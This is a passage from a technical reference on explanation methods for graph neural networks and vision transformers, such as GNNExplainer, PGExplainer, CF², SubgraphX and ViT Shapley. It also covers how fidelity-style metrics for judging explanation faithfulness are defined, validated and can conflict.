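where $f(G_m)$ is the probability of the originally predicted class on the masked graph. The first term rewards masks that preserve the prediction and the second keeps them small. The third pushes each value towards 0 or 1: it costs 0.69 for $m_e = 0.5$, 0.33 for 0.9 and nothing for 1. A second mask can select node features in the same way.

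In the three-edge example, keeping only a gives the same loss as keeping only b, and keeping both gives a higher loss because of the size penalty. GNNExplainer therefore tends to mark only one of the two edges, and which one depends on the mask's starting values.

Replacing an average over random subgraphs with the soft mask requires the loss to be convex, which the GNNExplainer paper acknowledges isn't true for neural networks. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that in the simple case where each neighbour adds its own term to the class score, the best subgraph contains exactly the edges with a positive gradient times input, which one backward pass would also find.

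### PGExplainer: one mask predictor for all graphs

Searching for a new mask for each explanation is slow. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), GNNExplainer took on the order of a hundred times as long as simple gradient methods to explain node classifications. *BrainNNExplainer* (2021) instead learns one mask for all the brain networks in a dataset. Sharing a mask makes sense only because each node corresponds to the same brain region in every network.

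PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), works for graphs of any shape because it trains a small network to predict the mask. For each edge, this network takes the vectors that the GNN computed for the two end nodes and returns a score $\omega$. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the formula that turns the score into a mask value during training:

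$$m_e = \sigma\Big(\frac{\omega_e + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how close the values come to 0 or 1. For $\omega = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, the mask value is 0.73 with $\tau = 1$ and almost exactly 1 with $\tau = 0.1$. The loss is again lower for masks that are small and preserve the prediction. After training, explaining a new graph takes only one pass. The PGExplainer paper reports that its explanations for graph classification improved AUC by up to 24.7% over the best earlier method. AUC measures how well the edge scores separate the correct edges from the rest.

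A drawback of PGExplainer, as *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes, is that it assumes edges enter the explanation independently of each other. It therefore can't represent "either edge a or edge b, but not both". If it keeps each edge with a probability of 0.5, a quarter of its samples contain neither.

### CF²: factual and counterfactual search

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are factual methods, which look for a part that is sufficient for the prediction. Counterfactual methods such as CF-GNNExplainer look for a small part whose removal changes the prediction, so they aim at necessity. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, combine the two in a method called CF². Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class and $q$ that of its strongest rival. CF² minimises

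$$\lVert M\rVert_1 + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha)L_c\big)$$

$$L_f = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 + q(S) - p(S)\big), \qquad L_c = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 + p(G\setminus S) - q(G\setminus S)\big)$$

where $M$ is the edge mask. $L_f$ is zero once the explanation alone gives the predicted class a lead of 0.5, and $L_c$ is zero once the rest of the graph gives the rival such a lead. If the explanation alone gives a mutagenic molecule a probability of 0.85 and the rest gives 0.3, then $L_f = 0$ and $L_c = 0.5 + 0.3 - 0.7 = 0.1$. The search would continue to look for edges that still support "mutagenic".

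The table compares what each approach would ideally return for the three edges. Where it lists numbers, they are the scores of a, b and c.

| Approach | a or b suffices | a and b both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one edge at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Smallest factual explanation | either a or b | a and b |
| Smallest counterfactual explanation | a and b | either a or b |
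| CF² | a and b | a and b |

CF² finds the complete set of relevant edges under either rule, but like the Shapley value, it doesn't show which rule applies. Running the factual and counterfactual searches separately would show which one does.

The two kinds of search also make different errors on real molecules. Tan and colleagues selected 2,301 molecules in which a nitro group on a benzene ring fully determines the label. GNNExplainer recovered 85% of the edges in that structure, but only 60% of the edges it marked belonged there. CF-GNNExplainer recovered 39% of the edges, and 66% of those it marked were correct.

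The terms need to be balanced carefully. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, ran CF² with the counterfactual term alone. On Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset, this version failed to change the prediction for 99% of the nodes, compared with 9% for CF-GNNExplainer. They suspect that the size penalty outweighed the rest of the objective.

### SubgraphX: Shapley scores for whole subgraphs

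SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), scores connected subgraphs instead of separate edges. Using Monte Carlo tree search, it starts with the full graph and removes nodes step by step along many branches, returning more often to branches that have produced high scores.

SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by treating it as one player and every other node as a separate player, then estimating the subgraph's Shapley value from random combinations of players. If we apply this to the edges in the example where a or b suffices, the pair of a and b scores 1 and the pair of a and c scores only 0.5, because b could replace it, so the search would correctly prefer the first pair.

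To save time, SubgraphX considers only the nodes close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph. This shortcut is less safe when the network classifies whole graphs. Jena and colleagues point out, for a related method called GraphSHAP-IQ, that distant nodes can still interact if the network processes the pooled vector nonlinearly. They also describe SubgraphX as impractically slow on large or dense graphs.

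### ViT Shapley: estimating 196 scores in one pass

For images, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, train a second ViT to predict the Shapley values. Their method, ViT Shapley, has three steps:

1. **Hide patches.** In every layer, set the attention scores of the hidden patches to a large negative number before the softmax. The other tokens then ignore them.
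2. **Adapt the classifier.** Hide a random number of patches and train a copy of the classifier to give the same probabilities as the original does on the full image. With perfect training, the copy outputs the original's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches.
3. **Train the explainer.** Show the second ViT the full image and let it output a score for every patch and class. For random sets of visible patches, compare the sum of their scores with the adapted classifier's output.

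With $v(S)$ for the adapted classifier's probability, the explainer's loss is the average of

$$\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

over images, classes and patch sets $S$, where very small and very large sets are the most likely. The scores must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Under these conditions the exact Shapley values minimise the loss, so the explainer can learn them without ever seeing a correct example.

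Covert and colleagues prove that the average error is at most $\sqrt{2H_{195}(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$, where $H_{195} = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{195} \approx 5.9$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact values. The bound is hard to use because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown and usually isn't zero. In the three-edge example, the exact scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a predicted output of 0.5 when only a is present, but the true output is 1. The loss of the exact values in that example is 1/6. In a more practical check, one pass of the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, with 120,000 runs of the classifier.

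Covert and colleagues added or deleted patches in order of importance and measured the area under the probability curve. They ran this test on 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and on a set of X-rays with abnormalities.

| Method | Photos, insertion (higher is better) | Photos, deletion (lower is better) | X-rays, deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.307 |
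| Chefer's method | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| RISE (averages random masks) | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.573 |
| Rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.694 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 |

Ranking patches by removing them one at a time was barely better than ranking them at random on the photographs. That fits the three-edge example, because a large object usually covers many patches that can replace each other. Another test measured the correlation between the hidden patches' scores and the drop in probability. For the correct class, ViT Shapley (0.711) was hardly better than Chefer's method (0.705). For the other classes, ViT Shapley scored 0.672, while the next best method, Integrated Gradients, scored 0.294.

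Strictly speaking, the explanations describe the adapted classifier, not the original. Covert and colleagues also got similar results for a classifier that needs no adapted copy because it was trained with hidden patches from the start.

### APEX: exact scores from a polynomial network

Integrated Gradients extends the Shapley idea to numbers that can change gradually. For a path from a baseline $x'$, such as zero, to the real input $x$, its scores, called Aumann–Shapley values, are

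$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

In an ordinary GNN, software can only approximate the integral. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, change the network so that it can be computed exactly. Their version of GIN replaces the ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and normalises only by multiplying by learned constants. The class score is then a polynomial in the node features. Each block can double its degree, so after $L$ blocks the score has degree at most $2^L$ and its gradient at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard integration rule, integrates the gradient exactly using $2^{L-1}$ points.

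With one block, a single point halfway between the baseline and the input is enough. For example, if $f = z + z^2$ with $z = x_1 + x_2$, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is zero, then the output is 4 + 16 = 20. At the halfway point, $z = 2$ and the gradient is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for both features. The scores are 5 × 1 = 5 and 5 × 3 = 15, which add up to 20.

The method, called APEX, needed 8 points for the four-block network in the experiments. "Polynomial" describes the network, not the running time. The running time doubles with each added block, so a ten-block network would need 512 points.

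The polynomial network was within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN on four datasets and slightly better on the fifth. APEX had better Fid+ and Fid- than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Integrated Gradients with 50 integration points. Exact integration probably explains little of APEX's lead over Integrated Gradients, since 50 points should already give nearly the same ranking on the same network. Feng and colleagues attribute APEX's results to the network and the scoring method together.

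APEX scores node features and can add up those scores for each node, but it doesn't score edges. Its scores can differ from ordinary Shapley values. For $x_1x_2^2$ with both inputs equal to 1, the Aumann–Shapley scores are 1/3 and 2/3, while the ordinary Shapley values, calculated by switching the inputs on and off, are 1/2 each.

### Searching for parts that work together

SeeExplainer, by Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, removes groups of edges at once without trying every combination:

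1. Choose the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the most edges as centres, and assign the other nodes to them by distance.
2. Split a group in two if the edges per node of the two halves add up to more than the edges per node of the whole. Repeat until no group meets this condition.
3. Remove each group, and each edge between groups, in turn and record the drop in the class score.
4. Keep those with a larger drop than the average for removing a single edge.

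When either edge a or edge b suffices, SeeExplainer finds them if they are in the same group, because removing the group lowers the output by 1, while removing single edges lowers it by 0 on average. If they are in different groups, it misses both. The splitting rule makes this a real risk. A ring of six atoms has one edge per atom, while two chains of three atoms have 2/3 of an edge per atom each, which adds up to 4/3, so the rule would break up a benzene ring, though it can leave a nitro group whole.

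Chen and colleagues report that SeeExplainer had the highest Fid+ minus Fid- on all ten datasets, for both GIN and GCN. On the mutagenicity molecules with GIN, it scored 79%, against 56% for the next best method and 6% for GNNExplainer. These scores are averages over five levels of sparsity, but SeeExplainer has no setting for the size of an explanation. Its score was nearly the same at every level, so it probably produced the same explanation each time. Without the sizes of these explanations, we can't tell how much of its lead comes from marking more of the graph.

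Image methods have the same problem when they build up an explanation one region at a time. A greedy search adds whichever region raises the class score most. If two regions matter only together, neither looks useful at first. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing the first $k$ regions together. Its method, TRACE, samples sets of exactly $k$ regions, keeps the sets with the highest class scores, and samples their regions more often in the next round. The greedy search then continues from the best set.

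Starting the greedy search with TRACE raised the insertion score on a large ViT from 0.843 to 0.868 for images that the model classified correctly. It also slightly reduced the computation, though greedy search still requires a lot. On ResNet-101, the search ran the network about 3,700 times per image with TRACE and 4,100 times without it.

### Different seeds, different explanations

Most mask searches start from random values, and the loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same network can end with different masks. Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer with three random seeds and used the Jaccard index to compare the ten highest-scored edges. They also compared explanations of a GCN with those of three other GNNs trained on the same data. RCExplainer, the most stable method overall, selects edges that explain a whole region of similar graphs.

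| Dataset | GNNExplainer, other seed | GNNExplainer, other GNN | RCExplainer, other seed | RCExplainer, other GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.37–0.42 |
| IMDB-B (film casts) | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.81–0.85 |

A Jaccard index of 0.18 means that two runs of GNNExplainer shared only about 3 of their 10 edges. The high values for AIDS are weaker evidence of consistency than they would be for larger graphs, because its molecules have 16 edges on average and two random choices of 10 would already reach about 0.45.

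GNNExplainer's explanations changed almost as much with a new seed as with a different network, so the different edges it marks for two networks are little evidence that the networks work differently. RCExplainer's explanations changed much more between networks than between seeds, as they should if the networks rely on different edges.

The quality of GNNExplainer's explanations stayed about the same across seeds, and Kosan and colleagues conclude that many graphs have several equally good explanations. In that case, each run can find a sufficient explanation and still be incomplete, like an explanation that marks only a when b would do as well. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but hides the alternatives. Running the search several times and reporting how often each edge appears would be more informative.

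### Grading a method on its own objective

Because $f(G)$ is constant for a given graph, minimising $-\log f(S)$, as GNNExplainer does, is the same as minimising Fid-, apart from the penalties and the soft mask. Kosan and colleagues give this as a reason for GNNExplainer's strong sufficiency scores. Attention weights are not optimised for Fid-, so comparing GNNExplainer with them on that score mainly shows that GNNExplainer's optimiser works.

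A search that optimises a faithfulness score can find parts of the input that score well without being faithful. Suppose a network gives a molecule a probability of 0.9 because of its nitro group, and the nitro group alone gets 0.85. A search might find a fragment of carbon atoms that gets 0.97, because the training data contained no such fragments and the network's output on them is unpredictable. The fragment's Fid- of −0.07 would be better than the nitro group's 0.05, although the fragment played no part in the original prediction. Machine learning normally guards against this with fresh test data, but an explanation concerns one network and one input, so there is no fresh data to test it on.

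One safeguard is to test an explanation with a measure it wasn't optimised for. Gu and colleagues' search maximises the same score that the insertion test plots. On ResNet-101, a better starting point for the search improved insertion from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened deletion from 0.130 to 0.142. On CLIP RN101, another convolutional network, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. Both scores improved slightly for two multimodal language models that answered questions about objects in images, so better insertion doesn't always come with worse deletion.

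Another option is to grade the explanations with a different network. Covert and colleagues' main tests used the adapted classifier both to produce the explainer's training targets and to grade its explanations. When they repeated the deletion test with a separately trained classifier, ViT Shapley still came first. When they instead retrained a classifier on images without the top-ranked patches, several other methods did better. They attribute this to the holes left by the removed patches, whose shape and position can reveal the object. Without position embeddings, ViT Shapley came first again as long as few patches were missing.

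Tan and colleagues compared their explanations with known answers. On the nitrobenzene molecules, CF² scored 99 and GNNExplainer 83 on a measure that combines necessity and sufficiency, the two conditions that CF² optimises. The gap was smaller in F1, which measures agreement with the known structure (72.6 against 68.9). The combined score ranked the methods in the same order as F1 on all three datasets with known answers, but the comparison included only four methods.

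## Removal tests on graphs

Two testers can get very different fidelity scores for the same network and explanation because they may compare different outputs or delete edges in different ways. Distribution shift can distort the scores further.

### Conflicting definitions

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write that Fid+ "removes the explanation and measures the output drop", which makes it a test of necessity. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, write "fidelity+ (also called sufficiency)", but elsewhere use "sufficiency" in its normal sense, for explanations that preserve the prediction. Their overview of earlier work lists CF-GNNExplainer, a counterfactual method, under sufficiency, not necessity. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) give the heading "Remove" to the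 formulas that keep only the explanation and "Keep" to those that delete it, although their text describes both correctly.

Papers also differ in which model output they compare. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* uses the change in probability. *F-Fidelity*, a later paper from the same group (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), checks only whether the predicted label is correct.

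The score also depends on whether the tester uses the network's original prediction or the correct label. Suppose a network wrongly classifies a harmless molecule as mutagenic because of a certain ring, and the explanation marks that ring. Removing the ring corrects the prediction. Fid+ is 1, the best possible score, if the tester checks whether the original prediction changes. But if the tester checks whether the prediction matches the correct label, Fid+ is 0 − 1 = −1, the worst possible score, even though the explanation found the cause of the error.

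Some papers take the absolute value of the change, so a Fid- of −0.07 becomes 0.07 and the explanation counts as slightly unfaithful rather than better than perfect. *Probing GNN Explainers* averages the change over a node and slightly perturbed versions of it. *BAGEL* (2022) argues that no single measure of faithfulness works for all datasets and types of explanation, and proposes two measures.

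### Graphs the network has never seen

Distribution shift is especially severe for small explanations. In MUTAG, a standard set of molecules labelled by mutagenicity, the nitro group treated as the correct explanation has only two edges and never occurs alone.

Amara and colleagues found that a GIN trained on MUTAG classified isolated toxic fragments as non-toxic, and that the fragments' internal vectors lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones. A sufficiency test would therefore reject these fragments as explanations even if they were exactly what the network had relied on within the whole molecule.

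They also scored three artificial explanations. "Truth" marks the edges known to determine the label, "Random" gives every edge a random score, and "Inverse" marks everything except the true edges. Of all the methods they compared, Inverse had the best sufficiency score on a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, and Random had the best on BA-2Motifs. Either the networks don't use the annotated edges or they respond unpredictably to fragments, and the score can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

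### GInX-Eval: retraining on the reduced graphs

Amara and colleagues' solution is to let the network get used to the reduced graphs:

1. Use the explainer to rank the edges of every training and test graph.
2. Remove the top 10% from all the graphs.
3. Fine-tune the trained network on the reduced training graphs and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
4. Repeat with larger fractions, up to 90%.

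The GInX score at fraction $t$ is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means that the removed edges carried information the network could not recover from the rest. A second score measures whether the most informative edges come first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

If accuracy falls by 0.3 when the first tenth of the edges is removed and then stays level, EdgeRank is 0.3. If the same fall happens only when the fifth tenth is removed, EdgeRank is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

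The validation used BA-HouseGrid, a dataset of random graphs whose labels depend on whether they contain a house or a grid. With fine-tuning, accuracy under Truth fell sharply once the first 10% of edges had been removed. Under Random it began to fall after 20%, and under Inverse it stayed the same. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under all three, so the ordinary test made even irrelevant edges look important.

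The results on the other datasets are harder to interpret. Amara and colleagues report that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer, RCExplainer and removing one edge at a time found less informative edges than Random did. But on every dataset except Benzene, Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth. They suggest this is because random selections include a few of the true edges, and because informative edges are strongly correlated with each other and with other edges. Random removal also spreads the damage over the whole graph, so it can lower accuracy without targeting the important edges. An explainer's failure to beat Random is therefore weaker evidence against it than it seems.

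Like Fid+, the GInX score can stay low when an explainer marks only one of two nitro groups, and Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the score can miss the loss of correlated edges until the last of them is removed. Zheng and colleagues point out that retraining also lets the network learn the class from the pattern of removals. For example, if an explainer marks the nitro group in mutagenic molecules and random bonds in the others, the network can learn to identify the mutagenic molecules by the gap left after removal. More fundamentally, the test measures what a retrained network can learn from the remaining edges, whereas faithfulness concerns what the original network computed.

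The procedure also needs a new round of fine-tuning for every explainer and every fraction. Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other metrics and annotated explanations, not for routine use.

### Robust Fidelity: removing fewer edges

Robust Fidelity, the method from *Towards Robust Fidelity*, leaves the network unchanged and removes only a random part of what the ordinary scores would remove. Let $S$ be the explanation and $C$ the rest of the graph. The two scores are

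$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1} = f(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(G \setminus S_{\alpha_1})\big], \qquad \text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2} = f(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(S \cup C_{\alpha_2})\big]$$

where $S_{\alpha_1}$ contains each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, and $C_{\alpha_2}$ contains each other edge with probability $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. The experiments used 0.1 and 0.9, so each test removed about a tenth of the edges in question, and averaged the results over 50 random samples.

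The theory behind the method assumes that a network is less reliable on less typical graphs. If a graph differs from the nearest typical graph by $d$ edges, the network is assumed to agree with the best possible classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^{\delta}$. For $\delta = 0.5$, that probability is 50% at 3 edges and 20% at 24 edges. The original Fid- often removes most of the graph, while the robust version produces graphs much closer to those in the training data.

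To validate the scores, the researchers created explanations of known quality. They started with the correct subgraph, dropped between 0% and 90% of its edges and added between 0% and 90% of the graph's other edges. They compared the scores with the edit distance, the number of edges by which an explanation differs from the correct one. A good Fid+ should fall as the distance grows, giving a rank correlation of −1 between the two.

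| Dataset | GCN, ordinary Fid+ | GCN, robust Fid+ | GIN, ordinary Fid+ | GIN, robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The improvement is large, except for GIN on Tree-Grid, where both versions rank the explanations exactly backwards. The paper suggests that GIN generalises poorly on this task because it was designed for classifying whole graphs. Alternatively, this GIN may not use the planted grid. The scores could then be right and the edit distance wrong, since edit distance measures agreement with the planted answer, not with the network.

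The validation also does not show that the robust scores detect superfluous edges, only that they detect missing ones. Fidelity scores ignore the size of an explanation, so the researchers held the share of added edges fixed when they calculated each correlation.

Very small explanations are also a problem. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the test leaves a two-edge explanation untouched in 81% of the samples. If removing either edge lowered the probability by 0.6, Fid+ would be only 0.19 × 0.6 = 0.11, so scores for explanations of different sizes cannot be compared.

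### F-Fidelity: random fine-tuning and a limit on removals

Zheng and colleagues see two remaining weaknesses in Robust Fidelity. A network may be unreliable even on slightly altered inputs, and a tenth of a large explanation can still be a lot to remove. F-Fidelity addresses both:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs from which random masks have removed up to a fraction $\beta$ of the elements.
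2. Remove a random fraction of the explanation, as in Robust Fidelity, but never more than a fraction $\beta$ of the whole input.

For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation of size $s$, the fraction removed from the explanation is

$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big)$$

With $n = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the test removes 5 elements from an explanation of 10, and 10 elements rather than 30 from an explanation of 60. The masks in the first step don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak the class through the pattern of removals. This also means we can use one fine-tuned network to evaluate every explainer.

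The limit also makes it possible to estimate how large an explanation should be. Suppose 10 of the 100 elements matter equally and the explainer ranks them first. As the explanation grows to 10 elements, the number of important elements removed rises to 5. Between 10 and 20, the test still removes half of the explanation, which includes 5 important elements on average. Beyond 20, the test removes only 10 elements, and at a size of 50 only 2 of those are important on average. The score therefore rises, levels off and falls, and the right size is where it stops rising. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for explainers that rank by Shapley values, assuming that the elements fall into distinct tiers of importance.

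The F-Fidelity paper validated its metric by replacing a growing share of a good explanation with noise, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. In the hardest test, which used Grad-CAM maps for a convolutional network on small photographs, a perfect Fid+ score would have a correlation of −1 with the noise level. The correlation was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for retraining, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity, so the first three tended to give higher scores to noisier maps. With another explainer on the same photographs, Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity both reached −1.00.

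The main experiments cover images, time series and text, so they are only indirect evidence for graphs. Removing an edge can disconnect a graph, and masking part of a photograph has no closely comparable effect. The scores also come from the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different edges than the original network does.

### Grading explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoid removal altogether. They reason that if an explanation marks the true causes of a label, a network trained to rely on the marked parts should still work when other properties of the data change. Their procedure is as follows:

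1. Split the dataset into four parts by some property, such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary network on one part.
2. Explain its predictions and find the connected subgraph that the explainer marks most often.
3. Mark every occurrence of that subgraph in the graphs of the positive class.
4. Train a new network with a penalty on the gradients of all unmarked nodes, which discourages it from using them.
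5. Compare the two networks on the other parts of the dataset.

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative improvement in percent:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{ordinary accuracy}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}} \times 100\%$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.77, EGS is 10%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks across four datasets, four types of GNN and eight explainers. To validate the score, they used the correct explanations. With GAT, these improved accuracy by 0.01% to 10.58% in all 32 combinations of dataset, property and split that the paper tabulates. However, each figure is the best result among the three parts not used for training. If the explanations had no effect and the three results varied randomly around zero, the best would still be positive about seven times out of eight. With GIN, the correct explanations sometimes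 reduced accuracy.

The score can also fail for reasons unrelated to the explainer. On graphs with planted triangles, most explainers scored exactly 0. The most frequent subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important and there was nothing for the penalty to apply to.

EGS measures whether an explanation still predicts the label when the data change, which is different from faithfulness. Suppose a network recognises mutagenic molecules by a ring that accompanies the nitro group in the training data. A faithful explanation would mark the ring and get a low EGS, because the ring stops predicting the label when the data change, while an unfaithful explanation that marked the nitro group would get a high one. The score may be useful to a chemist looking for the causes of a property, but it doesn't show what the original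 network computed.

### Why the metrics are not interchangeable

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) puts most of these metrics into a common form. To measure sufficiency, a tester keeps the explanation, changes the rest of the graph at random and averages the change in the output. To measure necessity, the tester changes the explanation and keeps the rest. A metric is then defined by how it measures the change in the output and which changes to the graph it allows. For example, Fid- deletes everything outside the explanation, while Robust Fidelity deletes a random part of what is outside.

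Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, the same explanation can get the best possible score under one set of allowed changes to the graph and the worst under another. A bank that had to certify its explanations could therefore pick a favourable metric, so they argue that it should have to disclose the details of the metric it used.

Their experiment is less conclusive than the proof. They used graphs with planted shapes to compare the sufficiency of explanations from three networks that select their own explanations. When the test could replace the rest of the graph with parts of another graph, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When it could only delete edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. The order of the two changed, but the gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, which was up to 3 points.

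A second result is that Fid+ doesn't penalize superfluous edges. Take a chain of nodes $u_1, u_2, u_3, \dots$ and a one-layer GNN that classifies $u_1$. Only the edge between $u_1$ and $u_2$ can affect the prediction. One explanation contains just that edge, and another contains the whole chain. Deleting either explanation leaves $u_1$ with no neighbours, so both get the same Fid+. Robust Fidelity doesn't help, because it deletes the relevant edge with the same probability however many other edges the explanation contains.

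To correct this, Azzolin and colleagues delete a fixed number of edges, $b$, from every explanation. If $b = 1$ and one edge is relevant, the test deletes that edge half the time in an explanation of two edges but a tenth of the time in an explanation of ten. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, Robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the score with a fixed $b$ fell from 54 to 34.

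The number $b$ should not depend on the size of the individual graph. If an explanation again has two edges, one of them relevant, a budget of 10% of the graph's edges would delete one of these edges in a graph of 10 edges and hit the relevant one half of the time. In a graph of 20 edges, it would delete both and always hit the relevant one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base $b$ on the average size of the graphs in the dataset. F-Fidelity's limit also penalises superfluous edges once it takes effect, but it is a fraction of each input, so it would have the same problem on graphs of different sizes.

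Even a perfect score may not be desirable. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. For a GNN that always maps different neighbourhoods to different vectors, as GIN is designed to do, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's class is the whole graph. For a node's class, it is every part of the graph whose messages can reach that node. These explanations are the same whatever weights the network has learned, so a useful explanation has to give up some faithfulness to be smaller.

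### Two ways to delete an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues show that deleting an edge, which all of these tests rely on, is ambiguous. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph, and the network recomputes everything that depends on the remaining edges, including degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero, so the weights on all other edges stay the same.

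Suppose a node averages the messages of three neighbours, each with a weight of 1/3, and a tester removes two of them. Under structural deletion, the surviving neighbour's weight rises to 1. Under message suppression, it stays at 1/3. For the node from the beginning of this reference, which has the value 1 and neighbours with the values 2, 2 and 5, removing the neighbour with the value 5 gives:

| Layer | Intact | Structural deletion | Message suppression |
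|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| GCN | 3.43 | 1.97 | 1.66 |
| GAT | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if every layer meets two conditions: adding a zero message never changes the result, and the weight of one edge doesn't depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both. GCN and GAT fail the second. A plain average fails the first, because zero messages still count towards the number of messages. When a layer adds up weighted messages, the difference at node $v$ in the first layer is

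$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{survives}} \big(c_{vu}^{\text{new}} - c_{vu}^{\text{old}}\big)\, m_{vu}$$

where $m_{vu}$ is the message from $u$ and $c_{vu}$ its weight before and after the deletion. The difference comes entirely from the edges that nobody removed.

Explainers face the same choice when they construct a ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore built two rankings of the edges for each graph with Integrated Gradients, gradually switching every edge on from zero. In the structural ranking, the switch acts before the network computes degrees or attention. In the message ranking, it acts on the finished message. They scored both rankings with both kinds of removal, taking out up to half of the edges and measuring the area under the curve of the output drop. With S for structural and M for message, $F_{SM}$ is the score of the structural ranking under message suppression. The comparison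 uses

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead under structural deletion, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead under message suppression. If $D$ is nonzero, the two rankings' relative score depends on the kind of removal.

They trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 models with two to five layers on nine graph classification datasets, using ten random seeds per depth. For GIN, the two kinds of removal gave class scores within 0.00001 of each other, as the theorem predicts. For GCN and GATv2, 11 combinations of dataset and network remained after they excluded classifiers that had learned almost nothing. $D$ was clearly positive in 10 of them, and in 9 each ranking did better than the other under its own kind of removal. For GCN on the Mutagenicity molecules, the structural ranking led by 0.89 under structural deletion and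 trailed by 0.22 under message suppression. The choice of how to delete edges can therefore determine which ranking appears better.

Two combinations did not fit this pattern. On a task that depends on the distance between two planted shapes, $D$ was positive, but the message ranking did better under both kinds of removal. On BA-2Motifs, $D$ was −0.26 with a confidence interval that includes zero, and $D$ changed from positive with two layers to negative with three or more.

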